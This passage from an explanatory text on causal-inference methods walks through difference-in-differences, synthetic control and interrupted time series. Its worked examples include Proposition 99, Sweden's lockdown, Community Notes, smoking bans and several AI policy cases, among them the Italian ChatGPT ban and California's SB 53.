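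Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that this happens generally. The two-way fixed-effects estimate is always a weighted average of every comparison between two groups over two spans of time, including those in which the comparison group has already been treated. The weights depend on the size of each group and on when it acted, and groups that act near the middle of the data get more weight than their size alone would give them. β can be read causally only if trends are parallel and effects stay constant over time. If A's harm had stayed at 90 in period 3, both comparisons would have given −10, and so would the regression. But safety measures often take years to work fully, as inspectors learn the job and old equipment wears out.

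Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a repair in 2021, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*. They estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period and never use an already treated place as the comparison. For places that first act in period g, the effect in period t is

$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1}\mid \text{acts in } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1}\mid \text{not yet acted by } t].$$

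ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. *Medicaid Analysis Solution in R*, a teaching exercise about the expansion of American public health insurance, gives the example of ATT(2014, 2015), the effect in 2015 for states that first expanded in 2014. The analyst can average such effects, using weights that suit the question.

In the invented case, ATT(2,2) is −10. The other two effects cannot be estimated, because every state has the law by period 3. If we add a state C that never acts and stays at 100, the method recovers all three effects and their average of −16.7. With the same extra state, the old regression's estimate changes only from 0 to −10. It gives no weight to A's harm in period 3, when the law reduced harm the most. The method therefore avoids the regression's false answer, but it can estimate an effect only while some comparable place has not yet acted.

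### Divorce law and suicide

Goodman-Bacon applied his decomposition to American laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers had found that fewer women killed themselves in the states that adopted these laws, although legislators did not pass them as safety laws. The standard regression gives an estimate of 3.08 fewer suicides a year per million women, and Goodman-Bacon splits that estimate into contributions from four kinds of comparison.

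| States adopting the law, compared with | Weight | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| States that never adopted it | 0.24 | −5.33 |
| States that had it before the data begin | 0.38 | −7.04 |
| Later adopters that had not yet acted | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Earlier adopters that had already acted | 0.26 | +3.51 |

The last row has the same problem as the invented state B. Suicides were still falling in the early-adopting states, so later adopters looked worse by comparison. Without that row, the weighted average is about −5.4, which is three quarters larger in magnitude than the kind of estimate that was published. The sign doesn't change, and the larger estimate slightly strengthens the case that the laws saved lives. The second row may also be misleading, because its comparison states already had the law when the data begin. They are a fair comparison only if the law's effect on them had stopped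 growing by then.

### Switching AI on and off by country

A few decisions about AI have affected one country but not others, which lets researchers compare them. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get round internet blocks rose, as did the use of Tor, which hides a user's location.

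*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers with over 36,000 users, found more mixed results. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first study's main finding was evidently fragile. Some Italians also evaded the ban and kept using ChatGPT, so neither study measures what programmers would do without it. The regulator had acted to protect personal data, and measures of coding output do not capture that benefit.

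Change.org, a petition website, provided a cleaner case when it added an AI writing tool in 2023. The company fully launched the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did so in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used Australia as the comparison after checking that petitions in all four countries had followed similar trends before the launch. They also left out 26 weeks when the company was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. Including those weeks in the "before" period would have contaminated it, much as anticipation does.

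Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, up from 110, and made petitions more alike. It did not make them more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3). This figure measures the effect of having access to the tool. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions in those weeks, so the effect of *using* it could be up to about twice as large, but even then the upper end of the interval would be under 3 points. If the public has limited attention for petitions, a better text may also draw supporters away from other petitions in the same country, so the tool could help each writer who uses it without raising the national average.

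The study that comes closest to examining a safeguard concerns LinkedIn, which began using members' data to train its generative AI models in August 2024. On 11 October it stopped doing so for members in Hong Kong after the privacy regulator there objected, and it resumed in November 2025. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared firms in Hong Kong with firms in Singapore for a year on either side of the restriction. Relative to Singapore, staff turnover in Hong Kong rose by about 15% of its usual level, and job advertisements stayed up 3.4 days longer, against an average of 31 days. The share of advertisements that led to a hire fell by 1.4 percentage points, from about 25%.

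These would be large costs for a privacy measure, but there are good reasons to doubt them. The study has hundreds of thousands of observations of firms but, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it effectively compares one treated market with one control. Anything else that happened to either economy that year can be mistaken for an effect of the restriction. They added South Korea, Taiwan and Japan as comparisons and reassigned the treatment among countries at random to see how unusual the result was. But if one market out of five is treated, there are only five possible assignments, so even the most extreme result has a one in five probability of arising by chance.

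Singapore is also an awkward comparison, for the same reason as state A, because LinkedIn kept training on Singaporean data throughout. For ten of the twelve months before the restriction, neither market's data had been used for training, so the restriction returned Hong Kong to roughly its earlier position while Singapore moved into a new one. If the models kept getting better at matching Singaporeans with jobs, the gap would grow without anything in Hong Kong getting worse. The strongest evidence that the restriction did make things worse in Hong Kong is that the share of advertisements leading to a hire recovered after LinkedIn resumed training on Hong Kong data. An unrelated cause would have had to reverse at the same time to explain that recovery, though LinkedIn publishes no measure of its matching quality that would confirm the mechanism.

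### Fifty states and one model

American states are passing laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the dates these laws take effect at first appear to be a clear case of staggered adoption. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have pursued their own rules, which would add a third date. An analyst might hope to compare California with New York during 2026, and both with Texas afterwards.

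Suppose frontier models contribute to 50 serious frauds a year in each state, and SB 53 leads a developer to add a safeguard that prevents 10 of them. The developer sells the same model nationwide rather than maintaining a less safe version for Texas, so frauds fall from 50 to 40 in both California and Texas. Difference-in-differences gives (−10) − (−10) = 0, even though the law has averted 10 frauds in every state. The more frauds the safeguard prevents, the more the estimate misses. The Y2K patch created the same problem, though less completely, because Italy still had some unrepaired machines.

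Callaway and Sant'Anna's method doesn't help here. It requires places that have not yet acted, and Texas has not passed such a law, so the method would treat it as unaffected and again estimate an effect of zero. In practice, Texas was affected from the day the developer changed the model. That day may have come before 1 January 2026, since several large developers were publishing safety frameworks well before California required them, and so already had some of what the law requires in place. Some developers will also have prepared for New York's law while complying with California's.

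Comparing states can still work for the parts of a law whose effects stop at the state border. If California protects employees who report a danger and another state doesn't, comparing the number of staff reports in each could help show the effect of the protection, as long as companies haven't extended it to all their offices. A duty on local hospitals or employers that *use* AI would suit this comparison better, because a hospital in Sacramento can change its practice without changing anything in Houston. To study effects on the model itself, researchers would have to compare developers the law covers with developers it doesn't, which is difficult because the largest developers all want Californian customers.

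A law that requires companies to report incidents will raise the number of reports even if it reduces the number of incidents, so incident reports, the obvious outcome to count, are also hard to compare between places. An analyst who compared reports in California before and after 2026 with those in a state that had no reporting requirement could easily conclude that the law had made AI more dangerous.

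## Building a synthetic comparison for a single place

Often only one place responds to a warning. In November 1988, after decades of warnings about smoking, Californians voted for Proposition 99, a tobacco control programme far larger than any other state had tried. The rest of the United States is a poor comparison for California. Cigarette sales per head were similar in the early 1970s, but by 1988 they were about 27% higher in the rest of the country. Comparing California with one similar state is also a problem, because analysts might choose different states and get different answers.

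*Synthetic control* replaces that choice with a calculation. The comparison is a weighted average of several places that did not act, with the weights chosen so that the average matches the past of the place that did. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal used it in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy, combining two other Spanish regions to represent a Basque Country without terrorism.

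### Finding the weights

Suppose town P runs a drive to replace its dangerous heaters before the fourth winter, and towns Q and R do nothing. The following fire counts are invented.

| Town | Winter 1 | Winter 2 | Winter 3 | Winter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (drive before winter 4) | 14 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Q | 10 | 18 | 8 | 20 |
| R | 20 | 13 | 18 | 10 |

A mixture of 60% of Q and 40% of R gives 14, 16 and 12 fires, which exactly matches P's record before the drive, although neither town resembles P on its own. In winter 4, the same mixture gives 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. P had 11 fires, so the drive averted an estimated 5. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of Q and R would have given 3.5, because it weights the two towns equally even though P's record is closer to Q's.

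The places available for the mixture form the *donor pool*. With real data no mixture fits exactly, so the analyst looks for the closest one. Let place 1 be the one that acted and places 2 to J + 1 the donors. Each place has k recorded characteristics X from before the response, which can include past values of the harm itself. The weights w solve

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{m=1}^{k} v_m\Big(X_{1m}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j X_{jm}\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j=1.$$

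Each v sets how much a characteristic counts. Analysts usually choose the v's so that the resulting mixture tracks the harm as closely as possible over the whole period before the response. The harm averted in a later period t is then

$$\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt} - Y_{1t}.$$

The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, which prevents extrapolation. The weighted average always lies within the range of its donors, so a place with more harm than every donor has no good synthetic version, and the poor fit makes this obvious.

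Matching places on past harm can also match them on causes that nobody recorded. Suppose places differ in some hidden trait, such as attitudes to health, whose influence on smoking grows and shrinks over the years. Their smoking rates would then not follow parallel trends. But a mixture that tracked California through many years of such changes would probably have roughly California's level of the trait. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, prove a version of this, in which the bias shrinks as the record before the response gets longer relative to the size of the random shocks. With a short record, the weights may only be matching noise.

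### Proposition 99

Proposition 99 raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and spent the money on health programmes and anti-smoking education, including a media campaign. It also led to many local rules on smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Abadie and colleagues had cigarette sales for every state from 1970, which gave them 19 years of data before the programme.

The comparison excluded states that had taken their own measures against smoking. Massachusetts, Arizona, Oregon and Florida introduced tobacco programmes before 2000, and seven more states raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents. The District of Columbia was also excluded, leaving 38 states. The characteristics to match were the price of cigarettes, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988.

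Five states received nearly all the weight: Utah 33.4%, Nevada 23.4%, Montana 19.9%, Colorado 16.4% and Connecticut 6.9%. Utah can make up a third of synthetic California because the mixture only has to reproduce California's smoking. In 1988, cigarette sales were 90.1 packs per person in California, 91.6 in synthetic California and 114.2 in the average donor state.

The two lines separate after 1988. By 2000, sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in its synthetic version. The gap averaged almost 20 packs from 1989 to 2000, a reduction of about a quarter.

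The estimate includes the effects of everything that set California apart from those five states after 1988, including a 1994 state law banning smoking in enclosed workplaces, which California might have passed anyway. It also measures taxed sales per resident, which are only a stand-in for the diseases the warnings were about.

Interference could distort the estimate in either direction. If hostility to smoking spread from California to the donor states, or if tobacco companies moved advertising money from those states to California, smoking in the donor states would have fallen too and the estimate would be too small. Cross-border shopping would make it too large, and Nevada's weight makes the estimate sensitive to such shopping. In 1990 California had about 25 times as many people as Nevada. If the tax led each Californian to buy one extra pack a year in Nevada instead of at home, recorded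 sales would fall by 1 pack a head in California and rise by about 25 in Nevada. Sales in synthetic California would rise by nearly 6 packs a head, and the gap would widen by about 7 without anybody smoking less. Abadie and colleagues cite evidence that such purchases were rare because most Californians live a long way from a cheaper state.

### First out of 39

A gap of 26 packs means little if the method often produces gaps that large where nothing happened. A *placebo test* checks for this by pretending that a donor state acted in 1988, building a synthetic version of it from the other states, and measuring the false effect. Abadie and colleagues did this for all 38 donors.

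Some placebo states had large gaps after 1988 because the method could not match them before 1988. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per head than any other donor in every year before 1988, so no mixture of the others could reach its level. Its mean squared gap before 1988 was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. The test therefore divides each state's mean squared gap after 1988 by its mean squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, and no donor's was as high.

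The p-value is the share of the 39 states, including California, whose ratio is at least as large as California's. California ranks first, so p = 1/39, or about 0.026. If one donor had a larger ratio, p would have been 2/39, or 0.051, just over the customary 0.05 threshold. Strictly, the p-value is only the chance that a state picked at random from the 39 would rank first, because the tobacco programme was not assigned to a state at random.

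With J donors, the smallest possible p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{J+1},$$

however large the effect. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 donors, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99, which no comparison of American states can provide. The LinkedIn study ran into this limit, since Hong Kong and four other markets allow nothing below 0.2. A large p-value from so few donors is not evidence that a measure failed.

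### Other answers from the same cigarettes

Published figures allow two other estimates for Proposition 99. Before 1988, California's sales were 22.5 packs a head below the national average, and ten years later they were 40.4 below it, so simple difference-in-differences gives about 18 packs. In an earlier regression, which Abadie and colleagues discuss, Fichtenberg and Glantz used smoking in the rest of the country to predict smoking in California. They estimated that the programme sped up the decline by 2.72 packs a year until 1992 and, after cuts to the programme, by 0.67 a year from 1993 to 1997, which adds up to about 14 packs by 1997. The synthetic control estimate for 1997 is 24.

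Much of the disagreement is about which states belong in the comparison. The regression included Massachusetts and Florida, which had passed similar measures, so its baseline contained some of the effect of tobacco control. The national average has the same fault and also includes California. But California was already diverging from the rest of the country before 1988, which would inflate the figure of 18. The synthetic estimate excludes states with similar measures and reduces the error from the earlier divergence, so it deserves more trust. Still, the estimates agree more closely on the direction of the effect than on its size.

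The method also leaves choices to the analyst. One of its attractions is that the weights depend only on data from before the response, so a researcher could settle the design without seeing how it affects the result. But Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) point out in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls* that the later data usually exist already, so a researcher can try several designs and publish the best, a practice called *specification searching*.

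They tested how much the choice of which past outcomes to match could matter, using simulated data with 20 places, 12 periods before the supposed treatment, and a true effect of zero. They tried seven common designs, such as matching all the past outcomes, every other one, the first half, the overall average, or just three. Each design alone gives a false positive 5% of the time, but at least one of the seven did so in about 14% of the simulations. With seven independent tests, the figure would have been 30%. Having 400 earlier periods hardly helped. Dropping the two designs that used only the average or three values did help, particularly with long records. Allowing only designs that fitted the past well did not reliably fix the problem.

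Ferman and colleagues then reran the Proposition 99 analysis in 14 ways. Eight designs fitted the years before 1988 very closely, and all eight showed effects of similar size. Their p-values ranged from 0.026 to 0.077. The highest is 3/39, meaning that two comparison states ranked above California. A test combining the well-fitting designs also gave 0.077. The original design matched on cigarette sales from only three of the 19 earlier years. Ferman and colleagues advise against this kind of choice, though they don't accuse anyone of searching for a favorable result. The finding that Californians bought many fewer cigarettes holds up well, but the p-value of 0.026 seems to overstate the strength of the evidence somewhat.

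A second example in the same article, on how an oil discovery affected income per head in Ecuador, was more fragile. All 14 designs fitted well but only two gave a significant effect, so a researcher who wanted a finding could have reported one of those two. Ferman and colleagues recommend reporting several designs and testing them jointly. This advice has had some influence. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a questionnaire for assessing studies, includes a check for whether the results hold under a different choice of characteristics.

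### Sweden without a lockdown

Most European countries locked down in spring 2020 but Sweden did not, so researchers built a synthetic Sweden from a mixture of countries that did. The mixture estimates what would have happened in Sweden with a lockdown. The harm a lockdown would have averted is the real Sweden's harm minus the synthetic Sweden's.

Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021), in *The lockdown effect*, estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have cut Swedish infections by about 75% and deaths by about 38%. The effect took three to four weeks to appear. Swedes reduced their movements a good deal without an order, though by less than in the lockdown scenario, so the baseline includes voluntary caution. The well-known estimates of millions of lives saved used a baseline that assumed people would not change their behavior on their own.

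In *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022) disputed the delay found in two earlier studies. They built a new synthetic Sweden for each of eight indicators and found sizeable effects within one week. They attribute the longer delay in the earlier studies, which relied on positive tests, mainly to how little Sweden was testing. Suppose real infections in Sweden rise to twice the synthetic level, but Sweden detects half as large a share of them as the donor countries do. Recorded cases are then equal, and the estimated effect is zero. The effect shows up only when Sweden starts to test more, so the policy seems to have acted later than it did.

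That explanation is convincing for infections, which a lockdown can reduce almost at once, but it would be less convincing for deaths, which lag infections by about three weeks. If Sweden's deaths had diverged from the synthetic figure within a week of the lockdowns, most of that gap would have come from infections caught before the lockdowns, so it would be a sign of a poor match.

Testing may also help explain why Born and colleagues found a much larger reduction in infections than in deaths. A rise in Swedish testing would have inflated recorded infections but not deaths, and some deaths from late infections would have fallen outside the study period. The 38% reduction in deaths therefore seems more reliable, though countries differed in which deaths they attributed to Covid-19.

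Excess deaths, the number above what is normal for the time of year, avoid that last problem but depend on the definition of normal. *The unseen toll*, another synthetic control study of Sweden, uses two definitions because comparing the number of deaths with its five-year average tends to overstate the excess, while comparing the death rate with its average tends to understate it.

All these studies also had little earlier data to match. California's weights were fitted to 19 years of smoking data, but Sweden's were fitted to only a few weeks of an epidemic that was just starting. Many mixtures of countries could fit those weeks and then diverge from Sweden for reasons unrelated to lockdowns, such as the timing of outbreaks in care homes.

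### A synthetic twin for every post

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can write a note correcting a misleading post. X displays the note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of these Community Notes in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They followed 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X attached a note to 6,757 posts, and the other 33,321 formed the donor pool.

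The researchers built a synthetic version of each noted post from the 1,000 donor posts most like it. They weighted the donors to match up to 12 hours of the post's history before the note, including its views, replies, likes and reposts, the author's following, and how reposts had spread from user to user. They used a regression to adjust for the remaining mismatch, then compared each post with its synthetic version over the 48 hours after the note.

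| | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The columns measure different things. The average post reached 1,975 reposts with a note and would have reached 2,234 without one, a difference of 259. If 259 is 46.1% of the reposts still to come when the note appeared, only about 560 were still to come, and three quarters of the spreading was already over. Speed therefore matters a great deal. Notes cut total reposts by 24.9% among the quarter of posts noted fastest, within about 12 hours, but by only 0.1% among those noted after 47 hours or more. Views of the late-noted posts grew slightly faster than they would have without a note, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

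Placebo tests can be far stricter with thousands of posts than with one state. Slaughter and colleagues shuffled the labels "noted" and "not noted" 100,000 times and never got an average effect as large as the real one. Refitting all the weights for every shuffle would have taken about a week each time, so they used a shortcut that ignores some of the uncertainty about the donors.

A tiny p-value does not rule out confounding. The posts whose notes raters approved may have contained more blatant falsehoods than the others, and might have faded sooner anyway. The results barely changed when the researchers used only donors whose proposed notes had scored highly, or when they also matched the posts' wording. A delay in X's system provides better evidence. In 2023 X typically displayed a note about an hour after its software had rated the note helpful, and reposts, likes and replies began to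 fall only after that hour. If the posts had been fading anyway, the fall should have begun before the note was displayed.

Other methods give similar results. Chuai and colleagues used difference-in-differences and found that reposts fell by 46% to 55% in the same months. In X's own randomised test, notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost. The effect on the post as a whole is plausibly larger, because each prevented repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed from it.

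Reposts and views are only indirect measures of harm. The study did not measure whether people held fewer false beliefs, and some users may have still believed a post but become reluctant to share it publicly. The study also could not test whether posts *without* a note came to seem more trustworthy.

### Who could be a donor for AI?

The EU AI Act applies across 27 countries, so for an estimate of its total effect, the EU is a single treated place, like California. Donors would have to come from outside the EU, and researchers would first remove those with similar laws, as Abadie and colleagues removed Massachusetts. At least 19 donors would have to remain for a p-value of 0.05 to be possible. They would all need comparable records of the same harm over enough years to match them to the EU, and such records barely exist for most harms from AI.

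Even a long list of countries might contain no valid donor. The Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, and a developer that complies by making its model safer everywhere also makes the donor countries safer. California's law raises the same problem.

For one laboratory's safeguard, the natural donors are rival laboratories. With six serious rivals, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or about 0.14. Displacement can also bias the estimate. Suppose the laboratory and its six rivals would each have had 100 frauds a month without the safeguard. The safeguard cuts the laboratory's frauds to 60, but 30 of the 40 frauds it prevents there move to the rivals, five to each. Every rival now has 105, so any weighted average of them is also 105, and the safeguard is estimated to have averted 45 frauds when it averted only 10.

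Community Notes suggest using smaller units. A laboratory that restricts suspicious accounts could use as donors the accounts its reviewers flagged but did not restrict, and match each restricted account to donors with similar earlier behaviour. That would supply thousands of donors and a usable placebo test, as long as the laboratory could tell when a restricted user had opened another account.

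A synthetic comparison works only for harms common enough to leave a record. If neither a laboratory nor the laboratories it is compared with have ever had a catastrophe, their histories are all zeros and every set of weights fits perfectly. When neither the real nor the synthetic laboratory has one after the safeguard is introduced, the estimated harm averted is zero, even if the safeguard prevented a disaster.

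## Reading a break in a time series

Some responses reach everybody at once. If a country bans smoking in every bar on the same day, it has no bars left to serve as a comparison, and other countries may be poor stand-ins. *Interrupted time series analysis* instead extends the country's own trend from before the response and uses the extension as the counterfactual. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when researchers can't randomise.

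### Level and slope

The usual model is a *segmented regression*, which fits one straight line before the response and another after it:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (T - T_0) X_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Y is the harm, T counts periods from the start of the data, and T₀ is the period in which the response begins. X is 0 before T₀ and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the old trend, β₂ the sudden change of level at T₀, β₃ the change of trend after it, and ε the remainder. Without the response the β₂ and β₃ terms would be absent, so the harm averted in period T is

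$$-[\beta_2 + \beta_3 (T - T_0)].$$

Suppose a town has 100 workplace accidents in month 0 and 2 fewer each month after that. New inspectors arrive in month 10. Accidents drop at once to 12 below the old trend and then fall by 3 a month. In month 10 the old trend gives 80 accidents and the town has 68, so the inspectors averted 12. In month 16 the old trend gives 68 and the town has 50, so they averted 18. Over those seven months they averted 105 accidents, or 15 a month. Comparing the average for the seven months before they arrived with the average for the seven months after would give 29 a month, because it would also count the decline that was already under way.

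The last term must multiply X by T − T₀, rather than by T, for β₂ to be the immediate effect. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a popular tutorial, originally used T. Both versions give the same two lines, but in the original β₂ is the gap between them extended back to month 0. For the town it would be −2, and a reader who took it for the immediate effect would miss ten of the twelve accidents averted in month 10. The tutorial's *Corrigendum* (2020) gives the equation above.

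The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting the harm changed at about the same time. Without comparison places, the estimate also includes the effect of any shock that coincides with the response, such as a mild winter or a recession. Analysts can add terms for the seasons and for other causes they have measured, or a second series that the response should not affect. They must also allow for *autocorrelation*, the tendency of one month to resemble the next, which makes the data less informative than the number of months suggests. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding beforehand whether to expect a jump, a bend or a delayed effect, to guard against specification searching.

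Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They expected an immediate change in the level of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar events, but no change in the slope of the trend, because the acute effects of smoke on the heart fade quickly. The model put admissions 11% below the old trend, with a 95% interval from 7.5% to 13.6%. But recorded admissions fell by only 5.6% between 2004 and 2005, from 10,378 to 9,802. Much of the rest of the estimated effect is a rise that the model projected but that did not occur.

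That rise might not have come even without the ban. Italian hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues list it as a possible confounder. If the test was finding heart attacks that doctors used to miss, and most hospitals had it by 2005, recorded admissions might have levelled off without a ban. The ban's effect would then be nearer 6%.

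### Cameras after a bad year

Authorities tend to put speed cameras where there have recently been many crashes. Some of those places are dangerous, and others have had bad luck that is unlikely to repeat. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one.

If 1,000 stretches of road are equally dangerous and average 2 serious crashes a year each, scattered purely by chance, about 53 of them will have 5 or more crashes in any one year. Those 53 will average 5.4. If the council then puts an empty camera box on each of the 53 and drivers ignore the boxes, those stretches will average 2 crashes the next year, a 63% fall that the boxes did not cause.

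Real roads do differ in danger, so only part of a bad record is luck. If sites average μ crashes a year and one site had x, a reasonable forecast for its next year is

$$\mu + r\,(x - \mu),$$

where r is the share of the variation between sites that lasts from year to year. With μ = 2, x = 6 and r = 0.5, the forecast is 4, a fall of a third without any camera.

A segmented regression can make the error worse. Suppose a site has 10 crashes a year for four years and 16 in the fifth. It then gets a camera that has no effect, and crashes return to 10 a year. The average before the camera was 11.2, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives an estimate of 1.2 crashes averted a year. In the regression, the high final year tilts the fitted line upwards. The line predicts 14.8 crashes in the first year with the camera and 16 in the second, so the estimates of crashes averted are 4.8 and 6.

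Britain's national safety camera programme reported in 2005 that 42% fewer people had been killed or seriously injured at its sites. That figure allowed for the national trend in casualties but not for regression to the mean. An appendix to the same report corrected for regression to the mean at a sample of urban sites, where fatal and serious collisions had fallen by about 55%. In its estimate, regression to the mean accounted for roughly 35 percentage points of that fall and the cameras for only about 10. The cameras therefore averted nearly a fifth of the collisions that would otherwise have happened, much less than the headline 42%.

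The usual remedy is to leave out the years that led to the site being chosen, or to compare the site with others that had equally bad years but no camera.

### Helena's missing heart attacks

On 5 June 2002 the small city of Helena, Montana, banned smoking in workplaces and public places. Opponents won a court order that suspended enforcement on 3 December. Sargent, Shepard and Glantz (2004), in *Reduced incidence of admissions for myocardial infarction associated with public smoking ban*, counted heart attack admissions at the local hospital during those six months. There were 24 from Helena, compared with an average of 40 in the same months of other years. Admissions from the surrounding area, where the law did not apply, rose from 12.4 to 18.

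The famous 40% fall was a difference of only 16 admissions. Its 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 31.7 fewer admissions, or a fall of between under 1% and 79%. Even if nothing in Helena changed, a count that averages 40 would typically differ from that average by about 6.

A 40% fall is also more than the biology can easily explain. Sargent and colleagues point out that secondhand smoke raises the risk of a heart attack by about 30%, so removing it might avert 12 of the 40 admissions if the whole benefit came at once. This estimate assumes that every patient had been heavily exposed. Pechacek and Babb (2004), in *How acute and reversible are the cardiovascular risks of secondhand smoke?*, a commentary printed with the study, called its results "provocative". *The effects of smoke-free legislation on acute myocardial infarction*, a later meta-analysis, reports that they put the largest fall one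 could expect at 18% to 19%. An earlier simulation, which Glantz himself co-wrote, predicted that extending smoking restrictions from 70% of American workplaces to all of them would prevent less than 1% of the country's heart attacks in the first year.

In *Effect of public smoking ban in Helena, Montana*, Glantz (2004) replied to critics by stressing that heart attack admissions rebounded once the court suspended the law. A reversal like this is often good evidence of an effect, as it was for LinkedIn in Hong Kong, but regression to the mean would also produce a rebound after six months of unusually few admissions.

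*Changes in U.S. Hospitalization and Mortality Rates Following Smoking Bans* (Shetty, DeLeire and colleagues, 2009) provides a better test, using national data to compare American regions with and without workplace bans. Heart attack admissions changed by −4.2% among working-age adults (95% interval −10.2% to 1.7%) and by +2.0% among older people (−3.7% to 7.7%). Shetty and colleagues then imitated the small studies by pairing every hospital in an area with a ban with every comparison hospital from the same period, which gave thousands of comparisons like the Helena study. The average effect was close to zero, and large falls and equally large rises were both common. Shetty and colleagues suspect that journals received mainly the falls, because a doctor who saw heart attacks jump after a smoking ban would probably blame chance and publish nothing.

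Ho, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *A Nationwide Assessment of the Association of Smoking Bans and Cigarette Taxes*, compared 390 counties that introduced comprehensive bans with 1,511 that had none, and likewise found no link with heart attacks. When they did not allow for each county's own level and trend, bans appeared to prevent about 25 heart attack admissions per 100,000 people aged 60 to 74. But the same analysis also showed bans preventing 7 hip fractures per 100,000, an effect nobody would expect within a few months. An outcome that the response should not affect is called a *negative control*. If it changes anyway, the analysis is picking up something other than the effect of the response. Glantz (2016), in *Why the data in latest study on smoke free laws*, argued that Ho and colleagues' data do support an effect on heart attacks.

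*Short term impact of smoke-free legislation in England* (Sims, Maxwell and colleagues, 2010) used a much longer series to study England's smoking ban of July 2007, with five years of national admissions from before the ban and 15 months from after it. Heart attack admissions fell by 2.4%, or about 1,200 in the first year, according to the news report *Heart Attacks Reduced By Smoking Ban*. Sims and colleagues think their estimate is smaller than others partly because they allowed for the decline already under way, and partly because English people were breathing less secondhand smoke to begin with.

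In Helena, a fall of 2.4% would have meant one fewer heart attack in six months. Distinguishing such a fall from chance by the usual standard takes about 7,000 expected admissions, or about 87 years of data from Helena, even if the analyst knows the baseline perfectly.

Other researchers still find larger effects when they pool studies. Akter, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Population-Level Tobacco Control Interventions and Health Outcomes*, estimate that smoke-free laws reduce the odds of cardiovascular events by 10% (interval 6% to 14%). They ran statistical checks for missing studies, but these checks can't correct for the lack of a comparison group in some studies. Bans may also have larger effects in countries where bars were smokier. For the United States and England, a fall of a few per cent fits the large studies best, including those in which the effect was not statistically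 significant.

### The antidepressant warnings

In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put its strongest warning on antidepressants for people under 18. In trials with children and adolescents, suicidal thinking and behaviour had been twice as common on the drugs as on placebo. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* notes that there were no suicides in those trials. The FDA extended the warning to people under 25 in 2007. Critics feared that doctors and parents would leave depression untreated, and that more young people would harm themselves as a result. If they were right, the warning caused more harm than it averted.

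The best-known evidence for this view is an interrupted time series that Christine Lu and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2014, using records from 11 American health plans. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below its projected trend among adolescents and 24% below among young adults. Poisonings with psychotropic drugs, which act on the mind, were 22% above trend among adolescents (interval 5% to 39%) and 34% above among young adults. That came to about 77 extra poisonings in a group of 2.5 million young people. Suicide deaths did not measurably change.

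Lu and colleagues used these poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. But the hospital code for them includes accidents and leaves out overdoses of painkillers and attempts by any other method. If the share of attempts involving psychotropic drugs rose from a third to 40%, recorded poisonings would rise by a fifth even if the number of attempts stayed the same. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected in the BMJ that the code was a poor measure and that surveys of teenagers and national hospital data showed no matching rise in attempts.

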